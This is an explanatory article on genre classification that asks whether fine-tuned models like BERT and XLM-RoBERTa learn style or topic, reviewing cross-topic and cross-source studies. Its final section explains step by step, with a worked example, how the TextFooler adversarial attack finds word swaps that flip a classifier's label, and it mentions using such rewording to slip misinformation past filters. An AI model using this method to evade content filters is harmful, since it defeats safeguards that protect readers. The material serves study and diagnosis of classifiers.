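# Do text classifiers learn style or content? Evidence from genre classification and adversarial edits

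## What are genre, style and topic, and how does a classifier learn genre?

Text classification is the automatic sorting of documents into categories, such as topics (sport or health, for example), languages, or favourable and unfavourable opinions. A genre classifier labels a text as a news report, a review, a legal text or a set of instructions, whatever its subject. Researchers want such labels mainly because of the web. Programs can collect millions of web pages automatically, but the pages come with little information beyond their addresses, so people who study them or train language models on them cannot tell how much is advertising and how much is journalism.

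Genre classifiers learn from labelled examples, and in most collections some genres are associated with particular topics. News reports are often about politics, and reviews are often about films or hotels. A classifier can therefore score well on news reports by recognising politics, so its score alone does not show whether it has learned how news reports are written or what they tend to be about. The same doubt applies to large language models that classify from a prompt.

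### Four terms and an example

A genre is a class of texts that share a communicative purpose and a conventional form. In *Automatic Detection of Text Genre* (1997), Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze added that the class must be open to new members. They count the editorial as a genre, but not persuasive writing, because sermons and advertisements have no common form. They also exclude John Donne's sermons, which share a form, because no new ones can be added. Linguists often use the term register, which means a variety of language associated with a situation of use. In *Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning* (2024), Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues trace the two terms to different disciplines, but note that the distinction has mattered little for automatic classification.

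Style is how a text is written: its function words (such as "the", "of" and "but"), tense, sentence structure, grammatical person and formality. Topic is what a text is about. Content is wider than topic and takes in everything a text says, including its particular facts and names. Here is one topic, a city's new hire bicycles, in three genres:

- News report: "The city opened 40 bicycle-hire stations on Monday, the transport department announced. The first half-hour of each ride is free."
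- Review: "I took the new hire bicycles out twice this week and loved them. The gears slip a little, but who can argue with a free half-hour?"
- Instructions: "Choose a bicycle at any station. Scan the code on the handlebar and wait for the click. Return the bicycle within half an hour to avoid a charge."

The topic stays the same throughout. The style changes from past tense and an attributed source to the first person and a rhetorical question, and then to a string of commands. The content also changes, but less. Only the reporter counts the stations, and only the reviewer mentions the gears.

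Nobody can fully separate genre, style and topic, because a text's purpose shapes both its style and its content. A writer explaining how to hire a bicycle needs commands, and one reporting Monday's opening needs the past tense. A review has to judge something, so a word like "loved" is part of both its style and its content. Sharoff (2021), in *Genre Annotation for the Web*, explains that one can define a genre either by the function a text serves or by its words and constructions, and then look for the link between the two.

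Topic is easier to separate from genre in principle, since a writer can treat almost any subject in almost any genre, but in practice the two go together. Haider and Palmer (2017), in *Modeling Communicative Purpose with Functional Style*, compared style and topic as evidence for eight genres of written German, with 400 training texts and 50 test texts per genre. Their style features covered parts of speech, verb forms, connectives and sentence length, along with some psychological word lists. Their topic features came from latent Dirichlet allocation, which finds groups of words that tend to occur together and describes each text as a mixture of those groups. Built from content words alone, the topic features did better by 2 to 4 points, with a best F1 (a score explained below) of 0.92 against 0.88. This lead is small, perhaps a dozen of the 400 test texts, and the topic method had also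 used those texts, without their labels, to form its word groups. Still, a classifier with hardly any grammatical information identified the genre correctly about nine times in ten.

### How a fine-tuned classifier works

Early genre classifiers used hand-picked cues. Kessler and colleagues used 55 of them, including counts of question marks, capitalised words and terms of address, on 499 texts from the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. Their systems sorted 61% to 79% of the test texts correctly into six genres, while always guessing the most common genre would have scored 33%. Choosing cues by hand lets researchers see what information the classifier receives and leave out topic words.

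A fine-tuned classifier is a pretrained language model whose weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) researchers have trained further on labelled texts. It learns which cues to use during this training. *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* (2023) describes a typical example, which uses the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. The model was pretrained to predict hidden words in 167 billion tokens of web text in 100 languages. Accurate predictions depend on both grammar and subject matter, so the model already contains information about both before it is fine-tuned on genre labels.

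Classification then runs in steps. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the classifier keeps at most the first 512. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in the base-sized model. Twelve layers then revise these vectors. In each layer a mechanism called self-attention mixes into every token's vector some information from the other tokens, in proportions that the layer computes from the vectors themselves. At the end one vector, *h*, stands for the whole text. For each genre *k* the classifier computes a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

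*z<sub>k</sub>* = *w<sub>k</sub>* · *h* + *b<sub>k</sub>*,  *p<sub>k</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *w<sub>k</sub>* is a list of weights for genre *k* and *b<sub>k</sub>* is a constant. The genre with the highest probability becomes the label.

Training lowers a loss, −log *p<sub>y</sub>*, where *y* is the correct genre. The loss is near zero when the classifier gives the correct genre a probability near one, and it grows as that probability falls. After each batch of texts, the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In the final layer, *w<sub>k</sub>* moves towards *h* when *k* is the correct genre and away from *h* when it is not, by an amount proportional to the error in *p<sub>k</sub>*. Any component of *h* that regularly occurs with news reports therefore gains weight for news. The same rule applies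 whether the component tracks the past tense or the word "parliament". The error signal also passes down through the twelve layers and adjusts them, which makes useful cues easier to read from *h*.

Accuracy is the share of texts that receive the right label. It can be high even when a classifier fails on rare genres, so researchers also report F1. Suppose a test set contains ten legal texts, and a classifier labels eight texts "legal", six of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of legal texts that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or 0.67. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the genres, so a rare genre counts as much as a common one. Micro-F1 pools all the texts, and it equals accuracy when every text has exactly one label. None of these measures depends on why the classifier chose a label.

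### Why a topic rule can win in training

In an invented collection, 90 of 100 news texts are about politics, as are 10 of 100 reviews (of political memoirs, say). A topic rule labels every political text as news and every other text as a review. It gets 90 news texts and 90 reviews right, an accuracy of 90%. A style rule labels a text as a review if the writer uses the first person, and as news otherwise. If it gets 80 of each right, its accuracy is 80%. The topic rule then fits the labels better, so training favours it.

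If the pairing is then reversed, so that 10 of the news texts and 90 of the reviews are about politics, the topic rule gets only 10 texts of each genre right, an accuracy of 10%. The style rule still scores 80%, provided that reviewers keep using the first person when they write about politics.

A neural classifier can add up the evidence from topic and style instead of relying on one rule. If the two cues are independent within each genre, the best weights are the logarithms of their odds, which are ln(0.9/0.1), about 2.2, for topic and ln(0.8/0.2), about 1.4, for style. Where the cues conflict, as in a political text in the first person, topic outweighs style and the classifier assigns "news" a probability of 69%. The combined classifier therefore gives every text the same label as the topic rule and is no more accurate, even though it has learned the style cue and its probabilities reflect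 it.

| Accuracy | Training pairing (90/10) | Even mix (50/50) | Reversed pairing (10/90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic rule | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Style rule | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both cues combined | 90% | 50% | 10% |

In this collection, topic is a confound, meaning that it varies with the label and can stand in for it. The topic rule is a shortcut, which works on the training data because of the confound and fails once the confound is gone. Researchers normally set aside a random part of their collection for testing, but this would not expose the shortcut because that part keeps the 90/10 pairing. How much real classifiers lose when topics change has to be measured.

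Some collectors try to weaken the confound between topic and genre when they choose texts. In *The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents*, Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić (2022) drew web pages at random for GINCO, a Slovenian genre corpus, to avoid false links between topic and genre. They also kept all pages from the same website together in either the training or the test data. Random sampling avoids the links that hand-picking sources would add, but it keeps those that already exist on the web, such as the link between recipes and food.

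### The label sets

A classifier learns from labels that people assigned, and label sets differ in what annotators judge. In *Functional Text Dimensions for the annotation of web corpora*, Sharoff (2018) built a scheme (FTD) based on a text's functions. Annotators judge, for example, how far a text tries to persuade the reader, on a scale of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2. A text can score on several of the 18 dimensions at once. One blog entry about software releases scored 2 for information and 1 each for instruction, personal narrative and appeal to the reader. Sharoff later trained classifiers on ten of the dimensions, using 1,562 English and 1,930 Russian texts.

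Ordinary web users classified the documents in CORE, the Corpus of Online Registers of English. Egbert, Biber and Davies, in *Developing a bottom-up, user-based method of web register classification*, designed a survey that leads a user through a decision tree of questions about a page's situation of use. Four users coded each of the 48,571 documents that *Exploring the composition of the searchable web* covers. The scheme has eight main categories and around fifty sub-categories. Henriksson and colleagues have since applied a 25-class version to 72,504 documents in 16 languages.

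GINCO has 24 categories and 1,002 labelled texts. *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* merges samples of FTD, CORE and GINCO into X-GENRE, which has 2,956 texts and nine labels: information, instruction, legal, news, opinion, promotion, literary prose or verse, forum, and other. To match the labels, the paper trains a classifier on each of the three datasets, runs it on the other two, and drops any label whose texts are scattered across several of another dataset's categories. Only 22 of CORE's 47 sub-categories remained. This procedure keeps labels that classifiers can transfer from one collection to another, whatever cue they use.

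The classes in the newest dataset are the furthest from style. Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026) released 1,111 web pages in *Babbar26 main × genre*, mostly in English or French, with five classes that depend on layout: article, list, landing page, item and interaction. For example, a page that sells things counts as a list if it shows a grid of products.

### How well annotators agree

The standard measure of agreement between annotators in this field is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Krippendorff considers data reliable at 0.80 or above, and considers values between 0.67 and 0.80 sufficient only for tentative conclusions. Nominal alpha treats all mismatches alike, while interval alpha, which suits graded scales, gives larger differences more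 weight, so their values are not comparable. Cohen's kappa is a similar chance-corrected measure for two annotators.

In *Genre Annotation of Web Corpora* (2020), Suchomel described problems with labeling web texts by genre. He reduced the Functional Text Dimensions (FTD) scheme to nine classes, trained six students to apply them, and explained their mistakes after a practice round. Agreement between the annotators on 1,356 documents, measured by nominal alpha, was only 0.497, and he postponed the project.

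| Labels | Annotators | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTD, graded dimensions | Trained master's students | Interval alpha 0.76 to 0.97, by dimension | Sharoff |
| Nine classes adapted from FTD | Six trained students | Nominal alpha 0.497 | Suchomel |
| CORE, main and sub-categories | Four web users per text | At least three agreed on 69% and 51% of texts | Kuzman and colleagues |
| GINCO, 24 categories | Two trained linguists | Nominal alpha 0.71 | Kuzman and colleagues |
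| Babbar26, five layout classes | Two annotators | 97.1% of pages; kappa 0.971 | Bournonville and colleagues |

The first pass on Babbar26 gave 84.5% agreement. The team then added rules for ambiguous cases and repeated the exercise on the same 1,110 pages, so agreement on fresh pages may be lower than the final figure. For comparison, Bournonville and colleagues cite alphas of 0.71 for GINCO and, for CORE, 0.53 on 56 sub-categories and 0.66 on the eight main ones. They warn that a coarse five-class scheme makes agreement easier. The CORE alphas match an experiment in which Sharoff had his own annotators apply CORE's labels to Russian web pages, so they do not measure agreement among the web users who coded CORE.

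Low agreement limits any claim about what a classifier "should" learn. The claim that it should rely on style assumes that the labels record style, and the annotation schemes differ on this. Suchomel told his annotators that style decides the genre and that content words are secondary. Sharoff deliberately kept linguistic features out of his guidelines so that he could later study the link between function and language without circular reasoning, although his annotators said that a list of informal features would have made them more confident. Kuzman and colleagues included such features because annotators notice them anyway and agree better when the guidelines list them. This introduces the circularity that Sharoff avoided. If the guidelines link imperatives to instructions, a classifier that relies on imperatives has partly recovered the guidelines. For Babbar26, the annotators based their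 decisions on layout, which is missing from the input of a plain-text classifier.

Annotators also disagree about genre, so it is not always clear whether a classifier has made an error. GINCO's annotators agreed fully on 73% of texts, partly on 19% and not at all on 8%. Henriksson and colleagues found that their best model levelled off at an F1 of 79%, and that scores rose above 90% once they removed documents with uncertain labels. They conclude that the ambiguity of web texts limits scores more than the models do. That is plausible, but removing documents with uncertain labels also removes difficult ones, so the gain could come from either change.

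The Brown Corpus labels a newspaper piece about a NATO meeting in Oslo as reportage, but Sharoff points out that a reasonable reader could call it an editorial. If a classifier labels the piece as opinion, we cannot tell from the corpus label whether that is a mistake, so this is poor evidence that the classifier relied on the wrong cue.

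## How far does accuracy fall on new topics and new sources?

Researchers have tested genre classifiers on unfamiliar texts in two ways. Some keep the same source, such as a single newspaper, and change which topics occur in which genres. Others test a classifier on a collection that different people gathered from different places. Scores fall in both cases, but only a controlled change of topic can show that topic caused the fall, because a new source also brings new labels, new annotators and texts that are easier or harder to classify. The main controlled experiments on trained classifiers date from 2011 and 2023. Results from 2025 and 2026 come from tests on new sources.

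### Reversing the topics of newspaper articles

Petrenz and Webber (2011), in *Stable Classification of Text Genres*, used the New York Times Annotated Corpus, which holds more than 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007, tagged by type and subject. They chose three genres (news reports, editorials and letters to the editor) and three topics that rarely overlap (education, defence and medicine). In their 12,927 training texts, every news report was about education, every editorial about defence and every letter about medicine. One test set, with 6,465 texts, kept these pairings. The other, with 13,710 texts, contained only the six pairings absent from training, such as editorials about education or medicine.

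As in the invented collection of news and reviews, reversing the pairings reveals whether a classifier relies on topic. Here, a classifier that used only topic would score 100% on the familiar pairings and 0% on the new ones, while random guessing would score 33.3% on both. A score below 33.3% on the new pairings is therefore a sign that the classifier is following topic, rather than simply failing to learn genre.

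Petrenz and Webber rebuilt five published methods with the same learning algorithm, a support vector machine, so that only the features differed. Of the two methods that did best on the familiar pairings, one used a bag of words, which records the words in a text but not their order, and the other used strings of four characters. Both did significantly worse on the new pairings, and the bag-of-words method fell below 33.3%. The method of Kessler and colleagues, which used hand-picked cues, did only a little worse on the new pairings. A version of it with extra part-of-speech cues did better than the original on the familiar pairings and worse on the new ones.

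That last result was surprising because a count of nouns or adjectives contains no topic words. To examine it, Petrenz and Webber started with 13 surface features. Seven were text statistics, such as average sentence length and the share of long words, and six were the frequencies of individual words, including "I", "me" and "therefore". They then added the frequencies of 36 parts of speech.

| Features | Accuracy, familiar pairings | Accuracy, new pairings |
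|---|---|---|
| 13 surface features | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| The same plus 36 part-of-speech frequencies | 87.1% | 72.5% |

The added features raised the score by 14.2 points on familiar pairings of genre and topic but by only 1.7 points on new ones, so most of their apparent benefit depended on the link between genre and topic.

Next, the researchers added the parts of speech one at a time. Adding the frequency of either plural or singular nouns raised accuracy on the familiar pairings but severely lowered it on the new ones. Adding past-tense verbs helped, and accuracy no longer differed significantly between the two test sets.

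The averages for each topic and genre explain the contrast. Plural nouns make up 8.0% of the words in articles on education, 7.6% in those on medicine and 6.3% in those on defence, but they stay between 7.1% and 7.5% across the three genres. Past-tense verbs range only from 2.9% to 3.3% across topics, but they make up 4.8% of the words in news reports, 2.5% in editorials and 1.8% in letters.

If genre and topic act independently, the estimated frequency for each pairing is the genre's average plus the topic's average, minus the overall average. For news reports about defence, the estimate for plural nouns is 7.3 + 6.3 − 7.3, or 6.3%.

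| Genre | Plural nouns, training pairing | Plural nouns, new pairings | Past tense, training pairing | Past tense, new pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 8.0% | 6.3% and 7.6% | 4.7% | 5.1% and 4.7% |
| Editorial | 6.5% | 8.2% and 7.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% and 2.4% |
| Letter | 7.4% | 7.8% and 6.1% | 1.7% | 1.7% and 2.1% |

In the training texts, editorials have few plural nouns and news reports have many. This difference comes from the topics, defence and education, so a rule based on plural nouns fails when the topics change. Editorials about education now have the most plural nouns and look like news reports, while news reports about defence look like editorials. A rule based on past-tense verbs still works, because news reports have the most and letters the fewest in every pairing of genre and topic, with editorials in between.

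One also can't tell from the grammar alone which features are safe. Singular proper nouns did no harm in this experiment, though they might seem tied to topic. Petrenz and Webber explain that in news reports, many of them are titles such as "Mr." and "Dr." and the names that follow, which appear whatever the topic. They do not claim that their list of good and bad features holds for other genres and topics, and they recommend testing each feature.

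They also call the complete reversal an "extreme situation". In the same newspaper, they found substantial links between genre and topic that changed considerably over the years, but no newspaper suddenly stops printing editorials about defence. The experiment therefore shows which features depend on topic but does not predict how much accuracy a classifier would lose in ordinary use.

### Fine-tuned classifiers on 25 topics

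In *BERT Goes Off-Topic*, Roussinov and Sharoff (2023) measured how topic affects fine-tuned neural classifiers, using many more topics. Their corpus contains 1.7 million English texts, each labelled by its source, a method called natural annotation. Reviews come from Amazon, informational texts from Wikipedia, news reports from a newswire archive, instructions from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, personal writing from personal blogs, and argument from a collection of partisan news articles.

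The sources have no common set of topic labels, so Roussinov and Sharoff inferred the topics with a model that learns a vector *ρ<sub>v</sub>* for each word *v* and a vector *α<sub>k</sub>* for each topic *k*. The better the two vectors match, the more probable the word is under that topic:

*p*(*v* | *k*) = exp(*ρ<sub>v</sub>* · *α<sub>k</sub>*) / Σ<sub>u</sub> exp(*ρ<sub>u</sub>* · *α<sub>k</sub>*)

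Each text is a mixture of topics, as in latent Dirichlet allocation, and its score for a topic reflects that topic's share of the text. For example, an Amazon review of a jazz album has the genre "review" because of its source, and its words make entertainment its highest-scoring topic.

The researchers trained the topic model on ukWac, a separate collection of 2.3 million web pages from the .uk domain. They chose 25 topics because that number gave the highest product of coherence (whether a topic's top words tend to occur together) and diversity (whether different topics have different top words). They named the topics by reading the keywords and some of the texts. The topic with the keywords "game", "club" and "team", for instance, is sports. One topic's keywords are months and years from leftover fragments of web pages, so it is not really a topic.

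To test a topic such as sport, Roussinov and Sharoff ranked the texts in each genre by their score for sport. They took 300 texts from the top of each ranking as a test set, and further texts from the top as an on-topic training set. The off-topic training set had the same number of texts per genre, taken from the bottom of each ranking. They trained one classifier on each training set, compared the two on the same test texts, and repeated this for all 25 topics. Each text was a random 1,000-character passage from a document. They removed numbers and punctuation to reduce superficial differences between the sources.

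They tested RoBERTa-large and BERT-large, two pretrained English models of the same general kind as XLM-RoBERTa. The table shows F1 averaged over the 25 topics and multiplied by 100.

| Training texts per genre | RoBERTa-large, on-topic | RoBERTa-large, off-topic | BERT-large, on-topic | BERT-large, off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 77.0 | 52.1 | 79.5 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 91.0 | 61.2 | 84.9 | 55.6 |
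| 1,000 | 94.9 | 78.8 | 85.1 | 68.8 |

With 1,000 texts per genre, both models scored about 16 points lower after off-topic training than after on-topic training. With fewer texts, the gap was 25 to 30 points. Increasing the training data from 100 to 1,000 texts per genre raised BERT-large's score by 13.2 points with off-topic training, but by only 0.2 points with on-topic training.

The paper's text gives different averages for the largest training sets, 86.4 on-topic and 66.8 off-topic, which match neither model's results. The paper also lists RoBERTa-large's scores for each topic, which average 94.9 on-topic and 78.1 off-topic. These averages support the table's figures and a gap closer to 16 points than to the 20 mentioned in the text.

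The drop varies widely by topic. With 1,000 texts per genre, RoBERTa-large lost only 2 points on geography (from 97.3 to 95.3) but 34 on software (from 96.0 to 62.3) and 33 on one of two politics topics (from 92.4 to 59.4). Roussinov and Sharoff found no clear pattern in which topics had the largest drops, and left the question to later work.

An ordinary test, on held-out texts similar to the training texts, would not have revealed the problem. In an example published with their code, Roussinov and Sharoff trained a classifier on 30 texts per genre that had as little as possible to do with entertainment. Its F1 was about 0.93 on held-out texts of the same kind, but only about 0.49 on texts about entertainment. When the training texts were about entertainment, the two scores were about 0.92 and 0.89.

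Each genre comes from one source, so a classifier may also have learned to recognise the sources, for example through habits that Amazon reviewers share. This could raise both the on-topic and off-topic scores, because the sources are the same in both. RoBERTa-large's on-topic score of 94.9 is slightly above the 93% that human raters achieved on a sample of the texts, which fits this explanation but does not establish it. Neither the on-topic nor the off-topic score measures how well the classifiers would handle reviews from another website.

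### Unfamiliar topics and confounded training sets

A classifier trained on the test topic has been trained on relevant texts, and it has also had less opportunity to learn to identify genre by topic. In an on-topic training set for health, the texts of every genre are about health, so topic can do little to tell the genres apart and the classifier has to learn other cues. In the off-topic set, each genre keeps its usual topics. Roussinov and Sharoff report that their Wikipedia texts lean towards entertainment, sport and history, and their newswire texts towards markets and politics. A classifier trained on such a set can use topic to tell the genres apart.

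A classifier can lose points on an unfamiliar topic even if it hasn't taken the shortcut of learning topics in place of genres. Reviewers might praise an album as "catchy" and a painkiller as "effective", so a classifier that learned what praise looks like from album reviews may miss it in painkiller reviews. The 16-point gap combines the effects of the shortcut and of unfamiliar wording in unknown proportions.

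A third training set, with texts of every genre about one different topic, such as travel, could separate the two effects. A classifier trained on it would have little chance to learn a topic shortcut and would have seen no texts about health. Its drop in accuracy compared with on-topic training would roughly measure the effect of unfamiliarity, and any further drop with the off-topic set would suggest that the confound also has an effect. The paper does not include this comparison.

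Even the on-topic sets do not hold topic completely constant, because the method picks the highest-scoring texts in each genre, and some genres have few texts on a given topic. Roussinov and Sharoff note that their corpus lacks texts about law outside news reporting. The "on-topic" reviews for law may therefore have little to do with law, and a classifier could still use legal vocabulary to pick out the news reports.

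In the newspaper experiment, Petrenz and Webber trained their classifiers on thousands of articles about each of the three topics and changed only which genre went with which topic, so unfamiliar subject matter cannot explain most of the fall. But their reversal is a harsher test than an off-topic training set, because it makes every topic cue point to a wrong genre. In an off-topic training set, the test topic hardly occurs, so the classifier has little chance to link it with any particular genre, though words that the test topic shares with other topics can still mislead it. The sizes of the two falls are therefore not comparable. Neither team tried the full reversal on a fine-tuned model, which would show more directly how far such a model relies on topic.

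*Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) reused the corpus with large language models that classify from a prompt. Roussinov and Sharoff had already tried this approach on a small scale with ChatGPT.

### Testing on other people's collections

In practice, people apply genre classifiers to texts from sources that the training data did not cover. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), for example, describes using Henriksson and colleagues' 16-language classifier to label web crawls in a much broader range of languages. The dataset includes the classifier's certainty for each label, so users can decide which labels to trust.

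Sharoff, Wu and Markert (2010), in *The Web Library of Babel*, ran an early test of how well classifiers transfer to new collections. They used six collections of web genres and two general collections of English, the Brown Corpus and the British National Corpus. They trained a support vector machine on each collection, using strings of three characters as features, and tested it on all the others. One collection, SANTINIS, has 1,400 web pages in seven genres, such as blogs and FAQs. A classifier trained on it scored 96% on held-out SANTINIS pages. It scored 40% on KI-04, a collection of pages that five people had bookmarked, and 13% on KRYS-I, a collection of PDF documents.

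*Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* summarizes these results as a fall from above 0.85 to below 0.40. That describes the worst cases well, but about a quarter of the 56 cross-tests scored above 40%. The best, from the British National Corpus to the Brown Corpus, reached 59%. Many collections also started far below 0.85, and only SANTINIS and KI-04 scored above 80% on their own pages. The scores within and across collections are not strictly comparable, because the tests within a collection used its original labels and the cross-tests used a smaller shared set.

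Topic was clearly one cause of the falls. Sharoff and colleagues looked at which features had the most weight for each genre. All the FAQs in SANTINIS came from two websites, one about hurricanes and the other about tax, and the characteristic words for FAQs included "hurricanes", "typhoons" and "tax". A classifier with those weights cannot be expected to recognise FAQs on other topics. The weights and the origin of the pages are the evidence for a topic shortcut here, since the low scores alone could have had other causes.

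In the same study, features that allow such shortcuts gave higher accuracy within SANTINIS. Strings of three characters gave up to 96%, while sequences of three part-of-speech tags gave 86%. Character strings pick up word endings and punctuation, which can be useful signs of genre, but they also pick up topic words.

Pretrained models have since reduced the fall but not eliminated it. In 2023, *Automatic Genre Identification for Robust Enrichment of Massive Text Collections* compared XLM-RoBERTa with several older methods. All were trained on X-GENRE and tested on a new source, EN-GINCO, a set of 272 English web pages labeled with the same scheme. XLM-RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell from 0.79 on held-out X-GENRE texts to 0.69 on EN-GINCO. The older methods, which included support vector machines and logistic regression, lost 15 to 23 points and ended at about 0.50 or lower.

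XLM-RoBERTa's micro-F1 fell from 0.80 to 0.68. With 272 texts in the test set, chance could move the lower score by 5 or 6 points in either direction, so the 12-point fall is probably real. Macro-F1 is less reliable on this test set. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that legal texts make up 0.4% of EN-GINCO, or one text, so a classifier's label for that text can shift macro-F1 by more than ten points.

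### Causes other than topic

We can't attribute the fall in accuracy to topic from the cross-source comparisons of 2010 and 2023, because several other things changed along with the topics. To do so, we would have to sort the new source's texts by topic and check whether the classifier does worse on unfamiliar topics, which these comparisons did not do.

First, genre labels can mean different things in different collections. Bournonville and colleagues describe the existing collections as having "mutually incompatible taxonomies", in which even categories with similar names can differ in scope. Sharoff and colleagues had expected the "help" pages in KI-04 to resemble the FAQs in SANTINIS, but their classifier gave the two categories very different weights. A classifier that has perfectly learned one team's definition of a genre will still make "errors" on texts labelled by a team that defines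 it differently. EN-GINCO reduces this problem by using the X-GENRE labels but does not remove it, because the training labels came from three older schemes with different annotators.

F1 also depends on the mix of genres. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of legal texts and wrongly labels 10% of news reports as legal. In a collection of 100 legal texts and 100 news reports, it gets 80 legal texts right and mislabels 10 news reports, so its F1 for legal texts is 0.84. In a collection of 10 legal texts and 190 news reports, it gets 8 legal texts right and mislabels 19 news reports, so its F1 drops to 0.43, even though its error rates for each genre are unchanged. X-GENRE and EN-GINCO have different mixes of genres, which may account for part of the fall.

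A test set from a new source can be easier in a new language than in one the classifier was trained on. In 2025, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues tested the same X-GENRE classifier again, this time also on small sets of Slovenian, Croatian and Macedonian web pages. It did very well on them, although its training data contained no Croatian or Macedonian. The researchers think this is probably because the makers of these sets had removed difficult examples and balanced the genres, whereas EN-GINCO is a random sample from a web corpus.

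The 2010 collections differed in the same way. Sharoff and colleagues measured annotator agreement on one of them, MGC. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for the whole collection but 0.55 for its randomly chosen web pages. Most of the agreement came from pages that the collectors had picked as clear examples of a genre. A classifier that moves from hand-picked examples to random pages is likely to lose accuracy even if the topics stay the same.

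Language can also lower scores, but it does not explain the fall on EN-GINCO. Within X-GENRE, XLM-RoBERTa scored 7 points lower on Slovenian texts than on English ones, and the older methods scored at least 25 points lower. EN-GINCO is entirely in English, which should have helped the classifiers, so the effect of the new source may be larger than the measured fall.

Web pages have also changed. Bournonville and colleagues compared their 2026 collection with KI-04, which dates from 2004. The median page now has 1.9 times as much readable text, and 19 script elements instead of one. A classifier that keeps only the first 512 tokens therefore uses a smaller part of the typical page, and that part may be mostly menus and notices.

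The largest recent fall comes from a 2026 competition in Arabic genre classification, in which almost everything changed between development and the final test. Teams in *AraGenre 2026* (El-Haj, Ezzini and colleagues, 2026) received 140 labelled training texts and a development set of 110 texts for trying out their systems, most of them synthetic. The final test consisted of 27,972 natural texts in modern standard Arabic, classical Arabic and several dialects. It included 74 specific genres absent from the training data, for which the teams received only names and definitions. Among the 13 teams with scores from both stages, the average fell from 0.93 on the development set to 0.53 on the final test. The score is the mean of two macro-F1 values, one for six broad genres and one for the specific genres.

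Much of this fall probably comes from the new labels. The six broad genres did not change, and the three best teams still reached a macro-F1 of 0.89 to 0.90 on them in the final test. The same teams scored only 0.51 to 0.57 on the specific genres. El-Haj and colleagues warn against comparing the development and final scores directly. Some of the specific genres are also partly defined by their subject or dialect, such as "administrative and secretarial jobs" and "Sudanese song lyrics". A classifier that ignored content would do worse on these genres, so relying on content is not a shortcut here.

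## How does an adversarial attack find a small edit that changes the label?

An adversarial attack is a program that searches for a small edit to a text that makes the classifier change its label, although a reader would keep the old one. It works on one text at a time, whereas tests on new topics and new sources compare scores over whole collections. Much of the research is about security, since people who spread misinformation have a reason to reword a rejected text until a filter accepts it. In genre classification, the edits give clues to which words a label depended on.

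*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) sets two conditions for a successful edit. The classifier must give the edited text a different label from the original, and an automatic similarity score for the two texts must reach a threshold. The score replaces human judgment because a search can try thousands of edits, too many for people to judge.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin and colleagues' attack, TextFooler, does not need to see the classifier's weights. It sends texts to the classifier and reads off the probabilities.

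1. **Rank the words.** TextFooler deletes each word in turn and records how the probabilities change. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
2. **List candidates.** For the most important word, it finds the 50 nearest words in an embedding space that its makers adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Nearness here is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way.
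3. **Filter them.** It keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. It also turns the text into a vector before and after the swap, using a separate model called the Universal Sentence Encoder, and rejects the swap if the two vectors are too far apart.
4. **Substitute.** If any remaining candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that most lowers the probability of the original label, provided that one does, and moves on to the next word.

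The attack fails if the words run out before the label changes.

The importance score has two branches. Let *Y* be the original label, *p<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) its probability for the text *X*, and *X*∖*w* the text without the word *w*. If the label stays the same after the deletion, the importance is the fall in its probability:

*I<sub>w</sub>* = *p<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) − *p<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*∖*w*)

If the deletion changes the label from *Y* to *Z*, the rise in the probability of *Z* counts as well:

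*I<sub>w</sub>* = [*p<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*) − *p<sub>Y</sub>*(*X*∖*w*)] + [*p<sub>Z</sub>*(*X*∖*w*) − *p<sub>Z</sub>*(*X*)]

The extra term moves words that can tip the decision up the list.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier gives the sentence "You should check the brakes before every ride" a probability of 0.55 for Instruction and 0.30 for Review, with the remaining 0.15 spread over other genres. The TextFooler attack would normally skip "should" because it is a stop word. In *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*, Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) adapted the attack to genre classifiers and also ran it with stop words allowed, as in this example.

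| Text | P(Instruction) | P(Review) | Label | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.55 | 0.30 | Instruction | |
| Without "should" | 0.40 | 0.45 | Review | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30 |
| Without "check" | 0.47 | 0.38 | Instruction | 0.08 |
| Without "brakes" | 0.52 | 0.33 | Instruction | 0.03 |

The other five words have lower scores, so the attack starts with "should". Suppose its neighbours include "obligation", which fails the part-of-speech filter, and "would", which fails the sentence filter. That leaves "must" and "ought". Substituting "must" raises the probability of Instruction to 0.57, while "ought" lowers it to 0.46 and brings Review to 0.39. Deleting "should" changed the label, but replacing it with "ought" does not, because "ought" gives the classifier some of the same evidence. TextFooler keeps "ought" and moves on to "check".

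Three replacements for "check" pass the filters. "Inspect" leaves the label as Instruction, by 0.43 to 0.42. "Examine" changes it to Review, by 0.44 to 0.41, and so does "verify", by 0.47 to 0.38. "Verify" has the larger effect, but the attack selects "examine" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original (a similarity of 0.93 against 0.90), and then stops.

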